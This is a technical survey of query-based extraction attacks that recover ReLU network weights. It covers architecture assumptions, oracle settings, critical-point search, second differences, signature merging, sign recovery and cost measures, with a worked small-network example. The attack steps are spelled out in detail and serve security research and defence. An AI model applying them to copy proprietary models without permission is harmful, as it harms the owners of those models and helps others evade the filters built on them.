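# Extracting ReLU networks from queries: architecture assumptions, query counts, time and memory

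## What extraction recovers and how its cost is counted

Model extraction recovers a neural network's weights, or a working copy of the network, from its answers to chosen inputs. The attacker reaches the network through an interface, such as a paid online service, and sees only the inputs and outputs. Companies often keep the weights secret because training can take a great deal of data, computing and expert labour. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, point out that extraction also makes other attacks easier, since someone who has the weights can readily build inputs that evade a spam or abuse filter, and can sometimes reconstruct private training data. They treat extraction as a code-breaking problem because a network, like a block cipher, alternates secret linear steps with a publicly known nonlinear step.

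*Reconstructing a neural net from its output* (Fefferman, 1994), which predates the attacks, proved that the outputs of a network with the smooth activation tanh on all inputs determine its architecture and weights, up to obvious symmetries and except in some degenerate cases. The theorem requires infinitely many exact outputs and gives no practical procedure. Practical work on neural networks began with imitation, which means labeling many inputs with the target's answers and training a new model on them. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) measured how closely such copies match the target. Even when trained with the target's own training data and random seeds, their copies of a clothing-image classifier agreed with it on 93.7% of test images and 65.7% of random inputs. To get an exact copy, they turned to computing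 the weights directly.

### A ReLU network and its linear regions

A ReLU network computes its output in layers. Each hidden layer takes the vector z from the previous layer, computes Az + b with a weight matrix A and a bias vector b, and replaces every negative entry with zero. This replacement, max(0, t), is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The output layer computes Az + b without applying the ReLU. Each row of A, with its bias, is one neuron, and the number of neurons in a layer is the layer's width. In a fully connected network, every neuron receives every output of the previous layer. The architecture is the number of layers, their widths, and the type of layer and activation. It can be abbreviated as a list of widths, so 784-128-1 means 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and one output.

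*Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) gives a 2-3-2-1 network small enough to work through by hand. Its input is a pair (x, y). The first hidden layer outputs u₁, u₂, u₃, and the second outputs v₁, v₂.

| Neuron | Value before the ReLU | At (2, 2) | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | x + y + 1 | 5 | 5 |
| u₂ | x − y − 2 | −2 | 0 |
| u₃ | 0.5x + 2y − 5 | 0 | 0 |
| v₁ | 2u₁ − 4u₂ − u₃ − 2 | 8 | 8 |
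| v₂ | −3u₁ + 4u₂ + 5u₃ − 3 | −18 | 0 |

The output is v₁ − v₂ + 3, which at (2, 2) comes to 11.

A neuron is active where its value before the ReLU is positive and inactive where it is negative. At (2, 2) the value for u₃ is zero, which makes (2, 2) a critical point of u₃. A neuron's critical points form its activation boundary, which for u₃ is the line 0.5x + 2y = 5. First-layer boundaries are always flat, forming lines in the plane and hyperplanes in higher dimensions. Boundaries of later layers bend wherever they cross the boundary of an earlier neuron. For instance, the boundary of v₁ runs along the line x + y = 0 until it meets the boundary of u₃ at (−10/3, 10/3), then continues straight up along x = −10/3.

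The boundaries cut the input space into linear regions, on each of which the same neurons are active throughout. The example has 18 of them. Inside a region the ReLUs do nothing but keep some entries and delete others, so a fixed matrix can stand in for them. Let Dᵢ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron of layer i and a 0 for each inactive one. For a network with r hidden layers, the output on that region is then

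f(x) = Γx + γ, with Γ = Aᵣ₊₁ Dᵣ Aᵣ ⋯ D₂ A₂ D₁ A₁.

The constant γ gathers up the biases in the same fashion. With two hidden layers it is A₃D₂A₂D₁b₁ + A₃D₂b₂ + b₃.

Two regions meet at (2, 2). Just below the line 0.5x + 2y = 5, only u₁ and v₁ are active, and f = 2x + 2y + 3. Just above it, u₃ is also active, and f = 1.5x + 8. (Liu and colleagues print the slope above the line as (2.5, 4), but this is a sign error; their weights give (1.5, 0).) Both formulas give 11 at (2, 2) because a ReLU network is continuous, but the slope jumps from (2, 2) to (1.5, 0), a change of (−0.5, −2). This change is the weight vector of u₃, (0.5, 2), times −1, the product of the weights on the path from u₃ through v₁ to the output.

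Nearly every algorithm for exact extraction depends on this jump in slope. Someone who sees only outputs can measure the slope on either side of a crease, and for a first-layer neuron the difference is a multiple of the neuron's weights. For a neuron in a deeper layer, the difference is a multiple of its weights combined with the local linear map of the layers before it. The usual procedure is therefore layer-by-layer extraction, which recovers the first layer, uses it to recover the second, and so on.

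### What the answers can and cannot determine

No set of queries can determine the weights uniquely, because different weights can give the same function. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, state the two standard symmetries. Reordering the neurons of a hidden layer preserves the function if the columns of the next weight matrix are reordered to match. Multiplying a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number also preserves it if the neuron's outgoing weights are divided by the same number. Doubling u₃ in the example gives it weights (1, 4) and bias −10, and halving its outgoing weights from −1 and 5 to −0.5 and 2.5 cancels the change. Output neurons can't be rescaled this way because no later layer could undo the scaling.

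Rescaling removes one degree of freedom per hidden neuron. The example network has 20 weights and biases and 5 hidden neurons, so its function depends on 15 independent quantities. Grillo and Montúfar prove that this count, parameters minus hidden neurons, is right for every architecture whose input and hidden layers all have width two or more.

A negative factor doesn't work, because ReLU keeps positive inputs but sets negative ones to zero. For example, the network returns 11 on the input (2, 3). Multiplying the weights and bias of u₃ by −1 and negating its outgoing weights to compensate changes the output to 13.

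Algorithms therefore tend to recover a neuron in two stages. The first finds its signature, the weight vector up to an unknown non-zero factor. Some papers fix that factor by dividing by the first entry, which turns (0.5, 2) into (1, 4). Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, instead scale the vector to length one and make the first non-zero entry positive, which gives about (0.243, 0.970). A signature fixes the direction of a first-layer boundary but not its position. A single critical point is enough to fix the position. For example, with signature (1, 4) and critical point (2, 2), the bias b must satisfy 2 + 8 + b = 0, so b = −10. The second stage, sign recovery, determines which side of the boundary the neuron is active on. Each neuron's sign is a single bit, but a layer of d neurons has 2^d combinations of signs, so guessing them all at once quickly becomes infeasible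 as d grows.

Are reordering and rescaling the only ambiguities? Often, but not always. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives a 2-3-1 network that defeats sign recovery altogether:

ReLU(x + y − 2) + ReLU(−x − 1) + ReLU(−y − 1) − 6.

Flipping the sign inside all three ReLUs and changing the constant from −6 to −10 leaves the function the same. This is because ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, so each flip leaves a linear term, and here the three terms add up to −4. With one hidden layer such cases are exceptional, in the sense that arbitrarily close to any network there is another with only the standard symmetries. For deeper networks, Grillo and Montúfar show that every architecture they cover has an open set of weights with only the standard symmetries. But they also construct an open set with a further continuous redundancy, which small changes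 to the weights don't remove, even though no neuron in those networks is superfluous. An algorithm can therefore work correctly and still return weights that no reordering and rescaling will turn into the originals.

### How close a copy has to be

The usual goal is a copy with the same outputs, whatever its weights. Carlini and colleagues (2020) call two networks f and g (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs S if |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for at least a share 1 − δ of the inputs in S. The error can therefore exceed ε on at most a share δ of the inputs. Liu and colleagues first divide the error by f(x), so error figures from the two papers are not directly comparable. An error of 0.011 on an output of 11 counts as 0.011 under the first definition and as 0.001 under the second.

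The choice of S matters just as much. On the unit square, where x and y both lie between 0 and 1, the example's first neuron is always active and u₂ and u₃ never are, so no boundary crosses the inside of the square and the network reduces to 2x + 2y + 3. A copy that computes this formula with no hidden neurons is (0, 0)-functionally equivalent to the network on the square, but its output is wrong by 2 at (2, 3).

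A persistent neuron is active on all or almost all of the inputs tried, and a dead neuron is inactive on all or almost all of them. Dead neurons do little harm to a copy because they contribute almost nothing to the output. A persistent neuron affects the output but shows no crease to measure.

Since δ can be large, a small ε may hold for only part of the input space. For a network with eight hidden layers trained on the CIFAR-10 image set, Liu and colleagues report a relative ε of 3.64 × 10⁻⁴ at δ = 0.26, so about a quarter of the inputs fall outside the guarantee.

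### What the oracle returns

The attacker sees the network as an oracle, a black box that takes an input and returns an answer. A query is one input and its answer. Jagielski and colleagues sorted oracles by how much an answer reveals, and *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) numbers the settings from S1 to S5.

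| Setting | Answer to one query |
|---|---|
| S1, hard label | The name of the most likely class |
| S2 | That class and its probability |
| S3 | The k most likely classes and their probabilities |
| S4 | The probabilities of all classes |
| S5, raw output | The exact numbers from the last layer |

A raw-output oracle reveals much more than a hard-label oracle. Suppose the example network sorted inputs into two classes by whether its output is positive. A raw-output oracle answers the query (2, 2) with 11, and nearby queries reveal the slopes on both sides of the crease. A hard-label oracle answers "positive" to all of these queries, giving one bit each time, so the answers don't reveal the crease at (2, 2). The settings in between have had less attention, but Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, note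 that their attack would also work with a full list of probabilities, since abrupt changes in slope remain visible after the conversion to probabilities.

Most of the literature adds four further assumptions. The first is that the attacker knows the architecture. The second is that the attacker may send any real vector as input, including ones that no camera or form could produce. An attacker confined to the unit square would learn only 2x + 2y + 3 from the example network. The third is that the oracle computes in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. This precision matters because slopes come from small differences between nearby outputs, and rounding errors can be larger than those differences. The fourth is that the network is fully connected. This still allows convolutional layers, which are common in image models, because a convolutional layer is also a matrix multiplication, with many zeros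 and repeated entries. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2020 that, of all their assumptions, only the use of ReLU or another activation made of straight pieces was fundamental to the attack.

### Four measures of cost

Extraction algorithms differ in what they need, and four measures cover most of the difference.

Architecture knowledge is the list of facts about the network's architecture that an algorithm must be given before its first query. One algorithm may need the exact width of every layer, another only the depth or an upper bound on the widths, and a third may work out the architecture during extraction.

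Queries are the easiest to count. Papers tend to give the number as a power of two, such as 2^21.5, which is about three million. The count grows with the input dimension, because estimating one slope by small differences takes one query at the point itself and one more for each input coordinate. That makes 3 queries in the example and 785 for an image of 784 pixels. The count also grows with width and depth, because there are more neurons to find and the deeper ones are harder to reach. Greater precision takes more queries too, since a search that locates a critical point by halving an interval needs about one more step for each additional bit.

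Time is the computation an algorithm does, excluding the oracle's work. Theoretical papers count arithmetic operations as a function of the number of neurons, or of width and depth separately. For their analysis, Canales-Martínez and colleagues assume exact real numbers and one unit of time per operation. They expect the number of bits needed in practice to grow only polynomially with the size of the network. Experimental papers report hours on a particular machine. The two measures can be hard to reconcile. For example, Canales-Martínez and colleagues' headline figure of 32 minutes is for a computer with 256 cores, which makes it roughly 137 core-hours.

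Memory is the most data the algorithm has to store at any one time, and papers seldom report it. Carlini and colleagues in 2020 judged an attack only by the number of chosen inputs and the amount of computation. Memory use usually has to be calculated from what the algorithm stores rather than taken from a measurement, as in this example. Liu and colleagues used 3,000 critical points to attack the fourth layer of a network with 784 inputs and layers of 8 neurons. At 8 bytes per number, the points alone take about 19 megabytes. Storing the 8-by-784 local map for every point would add about 150 megabytes. A program could recompute the maps each time instead, but that would take more time.

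Both the size and the shape of a network affect all this. A network is contractive if its layers do not get wider with depth, and expansive if some layer is wider than an earlier one or than the input. The example is expansive because its two inputs feed three neurons. Several methods rely on setting neurons' values independently, but no choice of x and y can do this for u₁, u₂ and u₃.

Claims about the resources extraction needs also vary in strength. A proved bound holds for every network in a stated class. Jagielski and colleagues prove a lower bound, showing that some networks of depth 2 and width 3k take on the order of p^k queries to extract, where p is the number of values each input coordinate can take.

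A heuristic bound depends on a step that its authors expect to hold but have not proved. Most of the "polynomial time" results for deep networks are heuristic, and Canales-Martínez and colleagues say that their attack, like most in cryptanalysis, can fail in unlucky cases. The 2024 hard-label attack, for example, assumes that polynomially many queries will catch every neuron switching on or off. But in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) found neurons in trained 20-layer networks whose chance of switching shrinks exponentially with depth.

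A run measured on one network and one machine is, by itself, little evidence of how long larger networks would take to extract or how many queries they would need. In 2020 Carlini and colleagues extracted a 784-128-1 network, with about 100,000 parameters, in less than an hour using 2^21.5 queries. Runs also differ in what they are given at the start. An end-to-end extraction works from queries alone, without being given the correct results of any step. The 32-minute run above wasn't end-to-end, because it recovered the signs of 2,048 neurons on the assumption that an earlier step had already found all their signatures. Liu and colleagues argue that the signature method it relied on would not have got that far in so deep a network.

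### When one method dominates another

One method dominates another if it needs no more on any of the four measures and strictly less on at least one. The comparison is fair only if both methods attack the same kind of network in the same oracle setting and reach the same ε and δ on the same set of inputs. A method that dominates on contractive networks may well lose its advantage on expansive ones.

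Architecture knowledge makes dominance harder to establish than if all four measures were numbers, because algorithms' requirements can't always be ranked. If one algorithm needs the depth and another needs a bound on the widths, neither requirement includes the other, so neither algorithm can dominate, whatever their query counts, running times and memory use.

Published comparisons of extraction methods rarely cover enough measures to show which method is better overall. On a 10-10-10-1 network, Carlini and colleagues' 2020 attack used 2^16 queries, 64 times fewer than the 2^22 used by Rolnick and Körding's earlier method. Its error at δ = 10⁻⁹ was also far lower, at 2^−42.7 against 2^−10.3. But the comparison omits time, memory and the knowledge of the architecture each method required.

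## Finding critical points and recovering weights up to sign

With raw outputs, an attack uses queries to recover weights in four steps. It searches for critical points, measures how the slope changes at each one, converts the changes into signatures, and then fits incomplete signatures together. This order has changed little since 2020, and *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) still lists the same steps. The 2-3-2-1 example network is small enough to work through them all by hand.

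### Searching along a line

The attacker picks a random line through the input space and looks for critical points, where the slope of the output along the line changes. If the slopes at two points on the line differ, at least one critical point lies between them. A simple binary search repeatedly halves the interval, keeping a half whose ends have different slopes. It takes about twenty rounds to locate a critical point to twenty bits of precision.

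Jagielski and colleagues replaced most of the halving with a calculation. Suppose the stretch from a to b contains exactly one crease. The output then follows one straight line out of a and another into b, and the two lines cross at the crease. If their slopes are m_a and m_b, the crossing point is

x* = a + (f(b) − f(a) − m_b(b − a)) / (m_a − m_b).

(Liu and colleagues mistakenly print the denominator as a − b.) A query at x* then checks the assumption of a single crease, under which the output there must equal f(a) + m_a(x* − a). The test takes five queries: two at each end to find the slope, and one for the check. Jagielski and colleagues got more than 20 bits of precision from it.

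In the example network, take the line y = 2. At x = 1 the output is 9 and the slope is 2; at x = 5 the output is 11.5 and the slope is −2.5. Extending the output linearly from each end gives two lines that cross near x = 3.78, at a value of 14.56. The oracle returns 13.67 there, so the interval must contain more than one crease. The attacker splits it at x = 3, where the output is 12.5 and the slope is 1.5, and repeats the test on each half. In the left half the lines cross at x = 2 with a value of 11, and in the right half they cross at x = 4 with a value of 14. The oracle returns the same values at both points. The first is a critical point of u₃ and the second is a critical point of u₂.

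The test can be wrong, since several creases may happen to produce the predicted value. Carlini and colleagues consider such cases pathological and say they do not occur in practice. A search that skips every stretch with equal slopes at its ends can also miss creases. On the line y = 2, the example network returns 3, with slope 0, at both x = −5 and x = 9, so the search would skip the stretch between them and miss the creases at x = −2, 2, 4 and 8.4. Cutting the line into short pieces before the search makes such a miss less likely but takes more queries.

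Some critical points produce no crease. The neuron u₁ switches on at (−3, 2), but v₁ and v₂ are both inactive there, so the change doesn't reach the output. The attacker has to detect u₁ at another point on its boundary.

With one hidden layer, a single line is enough to find a critical point for every neuron. Each neuron's value changes at a constant rate along the line, so a long enough line crosses every boundary exactly once, unless it runs parallel to one. Boundaries in deeper layers bend, and a line may cross them several times or never, so the attacker needs many lines. Carlini and colleagues estimate how many critical points to collect by assuming that each one is equally likely to belong to any of the N neurons. Well over N log N points should then include at least two for every neuron. For the later layers, they save queries by computing where the line crosses the boundaries they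 already know and searching only between those crossings.

### Second differences at a critical point

At a critical point x, the attacker picks a direction Δ and a small step ε, and computes the second difference

f(x + εΔ) + f(x − εΔ) − 2f(x).

The second difference is zero where the network is linear, because the changes on the two sides cancel. At a critical point x, one neuron's changes don't cancel. Let a be that neuron's weight vector, and suppose for now that the neuron is in the first layer. Its value before the ReLU is 0 at x, εa·Δ at x + εΔ and −εa·Δ at x − εΔ. The ReLU passes on only the positive value, so the neuron's outputs add up to ε|a·Δ|. Every other neuron stays in the same state, and its contributions cancel. If c is the combined weight of the active paths from the neuron to the output, the second difference equals cε|a·Δ|.

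At (2, 2), the critical point of u₃, three directions give these results:

| Direction Δ | Output at x + εΔ | Output at x − εΔ | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 11 + 1.5ε | 11 − 2ε | −0.5ε |
| (0, 1) | 11 | 11 − 2ε | −2ε |
| (1, 1) | 11 + 1.5ε | 11 − 4ε | −2.5ε |

Dividing the second row by the first cancels c and ε and leaves 4, so the weights of u₃ are in the ratio 1 to 4 or 1 to −4. In the diagonal step, their effects add up to 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 if the two weights have the same sign, and partly cancel to leave 1.5 if they have opposite signs. The result is 2.5, so the signature is (1, 4).

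The overall sign stays unknown. Weights of (−0.5, −2) would give the same three second differences, because each depends only on the absolute value of a·Δ. Flipping the sign changes the output only by a linear term, which other neurons could supply, so more queries around (2, 2) can't determine the sign. The attacker has to query points farther away. For deep networks, the general method of Carlini and colleagues tries every combination of signs in a layer.

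The attacker can also get the relative signs without a diagonal step, by moving off the critical point in one fixed direction, measuring the slopes along all the axes there, and doing the same on the opposite side. But the steps that measure the slopes must then be much smaller than the step off the crease, or they may cross it again, and very small steps lose precision. For values near 11, 64-bit arithmetic has rounding errors of about 10^−15, so with ε = 10^−6 the second difference of −0.5ε is accurate to about eight digits. Carlini and colleagues instead move and measure along the same axis, which lets them take steps orders of magnitude larger, and then use diagonal steps to recover the relative signs. In the example, any ε below 2 gives the table exactly.

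The formula above needs one query at x, two for each of the d axes and two for each of d − 1 diagonals. The total is 4d − 1 queries, which is 7 in the example and 3,135 for a 784-pixel image. Carlini and colleagues measure a slope on each side of the crease, with two queries per slope, for a total of 8d − 4. The extra queries allow for some error in x, since a slope measured a little way from the crease doesn't depend on x lying exactly on it.

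### Merging partial signatures

For a neuron in a deeper layer, the second difference has the same form, but the neuron receives the change ΓΔ instead of Δ. Γ is the local linear map of the layers before it, which the attacker has already recovered. No input direction is likely to change just one neuron of the previous layer, so the attacker can't read off the weights one at a time. Carlini and colleagues take random directions, measure a second difference in each, and solve the resulting linear equations for a.

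Neurons that are inactive at the critical point output zero, so their weights drop out of the equations. Carlini and colleagues expect this to affect about half the weights at a typical point, leaving only a partial signature. The neuron v₁ in the example, with weights (2, −4, −1), shows how partial signatures are combined.

| Critical point of v₁ | Active in the first layer | Change of slope, up to sign | Partial signature |
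|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | u₁ | (2, 2) | (1, ?, ?) |
| (4, 0) | u₁ and u₂ | (−2, 6) | (1, −2, ?) |
| (−10/3, 5) | u₁ and u₃ | (1.5, 0) | (1, ?, −0.5) |

At (4, 0), for instance, the slope change must be a combination of the weights of u₁, (1, 1), and of u₂, (1, −1). The only solution is 2(1, 1) − 4(1, −1), which gives the ratio 1 to −2. Merging the last two rows gives (1, −2, −0.5), the true weights divided by 2.

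As in the first layer, any critical point then gives the bias. At (4, 0) the first layer outputs (5, 2, 0), so 5 − 4 + b = 0 and b = −1, which is the true bias of −2 divided by the same factor of 2.

This merger is correct, but the two rows alone aren't enough to confirm it. They share only the entry for u₁, and any two vectors can be rescaled to agree on a single entry. For example, the other second-layer neuron, v₂, has a critical point at (0, 31/7) with partial signature (1, ?, −5/3). Merging this with (1, −2, ?) gives (1, −2, −5/3), which belongs to no neuron in the network. An attack must therefore check that rows agree on at least one entry besides the one used to fix the scale.

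Carlini and colleagues link two partial signatures if more than log d of their entries agree to within 10^−5, where d is the input dimension. They treat each connected group as one neuron and rescale its members to a common scale using the median ratio of their shared entries. If a signature is still missing entries, they follow the neuron's boundary into regions where the corresponding inputs are active.

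Grouping also helps the attacker work out which layer a critical point belongs to. A first-layer neuron has a flat boundary, so u₃ gives (1, 4) at every visible critical point. When treated as first-layer points, the three critical points of v₁ give different signatures, (1, 1), (1, −3) and (1, 0). Carlini and colleagues therefore keep signatures that recur and discard those that appear only once. But a false signature can also recur, as (1, 1) does all along the straight part of v₁'s boundary through (0, 0). Liu and colleagues found that such repeats, along with points that give too few equations, make the original method fail in deeper layers.

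According to Liu and colleagues, the original attack collects critical points until the number of groups with more than two members equals the layer's width. An attacker who assumed the wrong width would stop too early or never stop.

Once the attacker has all the hidden layers, including their signs, the network's output is a linear function of the last hidden layer. The attacker can then solve for the output layer's weights without new queries, because the earlier answers supply enough equations.

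### Query counts from 2018 to 2020

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) assumes an oracle that returns the gradient as well as the output. The gradient is the list of slopes along all input coordinates. A company might offer it to customers as a simple explanation of a classifier's decision, since it shows which pixels matter most.

Their algorithm handles one hidden layer of h neurons without biases, whose weight vectors must be linearly independent. It runs h binary searches along a random line to find critical points. At each one, the difference between the gradients on either side gives a neuron's entire weight vector up to sign and scale, so the algorithm doesn't need second differences. It uses O(h log(h/η)) queries, where η is the allowed chance of failure, regardless of the input dimension d.

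The attacker needs fewer gradient queries than ordinary ones because each gradient query returns more numbers. A 784-128-1 network has 100,352 weights in its first layer. An ordinary query returns one number, so the attacker needs on the order of 100,000 queries. A gradient query returns 784 numbers, so 128 queries could be enough in principle, and the algorithm comes within a logarithmic factor of that. Without gradient access, the attacker has to estimate each gradient from about d ordinary queries, and the bound becomes O(dh log(h/η)).

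Milli and colleagues proved these bounds but did not test the algorithm. Their experiments used a looser method that trains a copy to match the gradients and aims for high accuracy, a much weaker goal than recovering the weights. For a convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits, the copy needed 10 gradient queries to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 ordinary queries. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations, cites this result and gives a roughly tenfold reduction in queries for two larger image networks.

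Jagielski and colleagues turned the idea into a working attack on an oracle that returns only outputs. The attack uses the five-query search instead of halving, and second differences instead of gradients. They describe its query count as optimal up to a constant factor, which for one hidden layer means proportional to dh. The attack still requires fewer hidden neurons than inputs.

Their measurements fit that description well. The attack took 12 queries per parameter at every size tested, from 2^17.2 queries for 12,500 parameters to 2^20.2 for 100,000. At 100,000 parameters, the copy gave the same label as the original on 99.98% of test images.

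The last count, 2^20.2, is about 1.2 million, but the slides for the talk by Jagielski and colleagues list about 600,000 for the same size and the same 99.98%. The slides' figures for 25,000 and 50,000 parameters are also half the paper's. Carlini and colleagues list 2^20.2 for this attack in their comparison, so 1.2 million seems the safer number.

Jagielski and colleagues named three obstacles to extracting deeper networks. The attacker can't tell which layer a critical point belongs to, has only indirect control over the inputs of later neurons, and carries small errors from each layer into the next. Carlini and colleagues addressed the first two with the grouping and merging described above, and the third by refining each layer's weights before moving to the next.

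They report query counts for particular networks and give no formula for the whole attack. They say that recovering signs takes a linear number of queries even in the general case, where the computation is exponential. The table gives four of their results. The number of queries per parameter is their query count divided by their parameter count, which includes only weights, not biases.

| Network | Parameters | Queries | Queries per parameter | Bound on worst-case output error |
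|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 2^19.2 | 24 | 2^−27.4 |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 2^21.5 | 30 | 2^−24.7 |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 2^18.5 | 92 | 2^−40.4 |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 2^17.8 | 206 | 2^−23.4 |

The two networks with a single hidden layer need by far the fewest queries per parameter. This would be expected if a first-layer neuron needs one good critical point and a deeper neuron needs several, plus a search for the missing entries. But the deeper networks here are also much smaller, so fixed query overhead may account for part of the gap.

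### What precision costs

On the 784-128-1 network, Carlini and colleagues used about 2.5 times as many queries as the earlier direct attack, but their error was much smaller. They report a worst-case output error of 2^5.1, or about 34, for the earlier attack and 2^−24.7 for their own, which is almost a billion times smaller.

The 2020 attack needed roughly 100 times fewer queries than Rolnick and Körding's method for deeper networks. Abad and colleagues write that it needed 100 times fewer than the attack of Jagielski and colleagues, but on the 784-128-1 network it needed more queries than that attack.

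A copy can have a worst-case error of 34 and still agree with the original on 99.98% of test images, partly because the two figures measure different things. An error changes a label only if it changes which class scores highest, and test images occupy a tiny part of the input space. The worst-case error is taken over a much larger set, which Carlini and colleagues describe once as the unit cube and once as a ball whose radius equals the input dimension.

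A single wrong weight can also cause large errors. Jagielski and colleagues found that about 1 in 10,000 of their slope estimates went wrong. Since the attack computes the bias from the weights, a wrong weight makes the bias wrong too. The neuron is then inaccurate on every input, even when the coordinate multiplied by the wrong weight is zero.

They repaired most of this by keeping the extracted first-layer weights, adjusting the biases with gradient descent, and training a new output layer. In the worst case, this raised agreement for a 128-neuron network from 80% to 99.75%. This hybrid attack also extracted a network with 400,000 parameters, using 2^22.2 queries and reaching 99.31% agreement. That is still 12 queries per parameter, but unlike the direct attack, the hybrid attack requires training data.

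Carlini and colleagues instead use queries to refine their first estimate of a layer, which has a relative error of around 2^−15. From this estimate they compute where a neuron's critical points should be, which takes no queries, and then search a short segment around each predicted point for the true one. The neuron's value is exactly zero at every true critical point, so each one gives an equation for the weights and the bias. Solving these equations together cuts the relative error to 2^−35 or better.

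The search segment must be short, or the search will find another neuron's crease. Carlini and colleagues make the segment so short that about half the searches find nothing, and they solve the equations with a method that tolerates some wrong points.

Refinement adds roughly half a million queries, or a million if half the searches fail. A first-layer neuron with 784 inputs needs 784 crossings, so 128 neurons need about 100,000, at five queries each. The attack took about 1.8 million more queries than the earlier one, so refinement could plausibly explain more than half of the difference.

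A query count therefore means little without the resulting error. An attacker who only wants matching labels can stop early on a shallow network, but not on a deep one, because errors grow from layer to layer. Without refinement, Carlini and colleagues saw an error of 10^−6 in the first layer grow to 10^−4 in the second, which prevented them from recovering the third.

Carlini and colleagues reached at most 40 bits of precision, against a theoretical 56, according to the slides for their talk. If the network has several outputs, Abad and colleagues combine them to get a more precise estimate without extra queries.

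### Eight queries per coordinate

Attacks on deeper networks collect thousands of critical points, so the number of queries per point matters. Two results from Liu and colleagues give an estimate of this number. In both, the attack used 3,000 critical points and targeted the second layer of a network with 8 neurons per layer. The attack took 2^26.15 queries with 3,072 inputs and 2^24.21 with 784 inputs.

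Dividing by 3,000 gives about 24,800 and 6,470 queries per critical point. Dividing again by the number of inputs gives 8.1 and 8.3. Hence a rule of thumb:

queries ≈ 8 × input dimension × number of critical points.

This rule is calculated from Liu and colleagues' figures; they do not state it themselves. It also fits a third figure. For an attack on the first layer alone, with 784 inputs and 500 critical points, they report 2^21.59 queries, which is again about 8 per coordinate per point.

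The number is close to the 8d − 4 queries needed to measure slopes on both sides of a crease along every axis and diagonal. Subtracting 8 queries per coordinate leaves roughly 200 per point in both second-layer cases, which could cover the line search and various checks. This suggests how the queries are used, but Liu and colleagues give only totals for each layer.

The input dimension matters more here than one might expect, since a second-layer neuron in these networks has only eight incoming weights and about nine directions would be enough to solve for them. The likely reason is a test for critical points that belong to deeper layers. The test extends the flat piece of boundary around a critical point and checks whether the real boundary follows it, which requires the slope change along every input coordinate. A test that needs fewer slope measurements could save most of the queries in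 a narrow network with many inputs.

The rule is useful for rough planning. Liu and colleagues also attacked one layer of a network with 784 inputs and 16 hidden layers of 256 neurons, using 100,000 critical points. The rule gives an estimate of about 630 million queries, or 2^29.2.

The estimate of eight queries per coordinate per critical point is less accurate outside the cases it comes from. Attacking the fourth layer of the 3,072-input network on its own took 2^27.10 queries, or nearly 16 per coordinate per point. In the end-to-end run on the 784-input network, the first layer took 2^24.36 queries with 500 critical points, or about 55 per coordinate per point. Eight is better read as the count for a layer that is easy to recover than as an average.

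## Recovering the signs of neurons

Signature recovery gives each neuron's boundary but not the side on which the neuron is active. The attacker has to find that side for every neuron in a layer before starting on the next layer.

### What one wrong sign does

To recover the second layer, the attacker needs to know which first-layer neurons are active at each critical point. Suppose the attacker has given u₃ the wrong sign. At (−10/3, 5), a critical point of v₁, the neurons u₁ and u₃ are active and the slope changes by (1.5, 0). The attacker believes that only u₁ is active, so the change should be a multiple of u₁'s weights, (1, 1). Because it isn't, the equations have no solution.

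The mistake is harder to spot at (0, 0), another critical point of v₁. Here the attacker wrongly takes u₃ to be active. The equations do have a solution, but it gives the connection from u₃ to v₁ a weight of 0 instead of the true weight of −1.

*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) reports that signature recovery fails in the following layers if even one sign is wrong. It also reports that in an otherwise correct copy of a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons, flipping the sign of one hard-to-recover neuron reduced agreement with the original's predictions to 94.5%. Five flips reduced it to between 55% and 68%, and 28 flips to 26.8%.

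### Trying every combination

For a layer of n neurons, the exhaustive search of Carlini and colleagues covers 2^n combinations of signs. That is 65,536 combinations for 16 neurons and 2^256, or about 10^77, for 256 neurons.

Only the computing time grows this fast. The attacker can check different combinations against the same stored answers, so the search needs few extra queries. It also needs little memory, because it can hold one combination at a time, which takes n bits on top of the layer's weights. (This figure comes from what the search has to store, since the papers don't report its memory use.)

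Foerster and colleagues timed the search on a laptop processor at 76 seconds for a layer of 5 neurons and 194 seconds for 20. They give approximate times of 36 hours for 25 neurons and 62 days for 30. Those last two figures may be too high, since they work out to four or five milliseconds per combination of signs, compared with under 0.2 milliseconds for 20 neurons. At the faster rate, 30 neurons would take a little over two days. But every extra neuron doubles the time, so 60 neurons would still take millions of years.

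### Solving for the inactive neurons

An attacker can recover a neuron's sign without exhaustive search if they can change its value while keeping the rest of its layer fixed. If the output changes, the neuron is active; otherwise it is inactive. The attacker already knows the neuron's value up to sign, so knowing whether it is active determines the sign. Carlini and colleagues used this method on sufficiently contractive networks, solving a separate set of equations for each neuron.

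Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a way to do the whole layer with one system of equations:

1. From a random input x, take several small steps and query how much each one changes the output.
2. For each step, use the earlier layers and the signatures to compute how much every neuron in the target layer changes.
3. Solve for the coefficients that turn the neurons' changes into the output's changes.
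4. Treat neurons with a coefficient of zero as inactive at x and the others as active, and choose the signs to match.

The unknown signs don't interfere with the third step. Reversing a neuron reverses its coefficient, but a coefficient of zero stays zero.

The method works on the second layer of the example network. From the signatures and biases, the attacker knows v₁ and v₂ only as multiples of

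p = u₁ − 2u₂ − 0.5u₃ − 1 and q = u₁ − (4/3)u₂ − (5/3)u₃ + 1.

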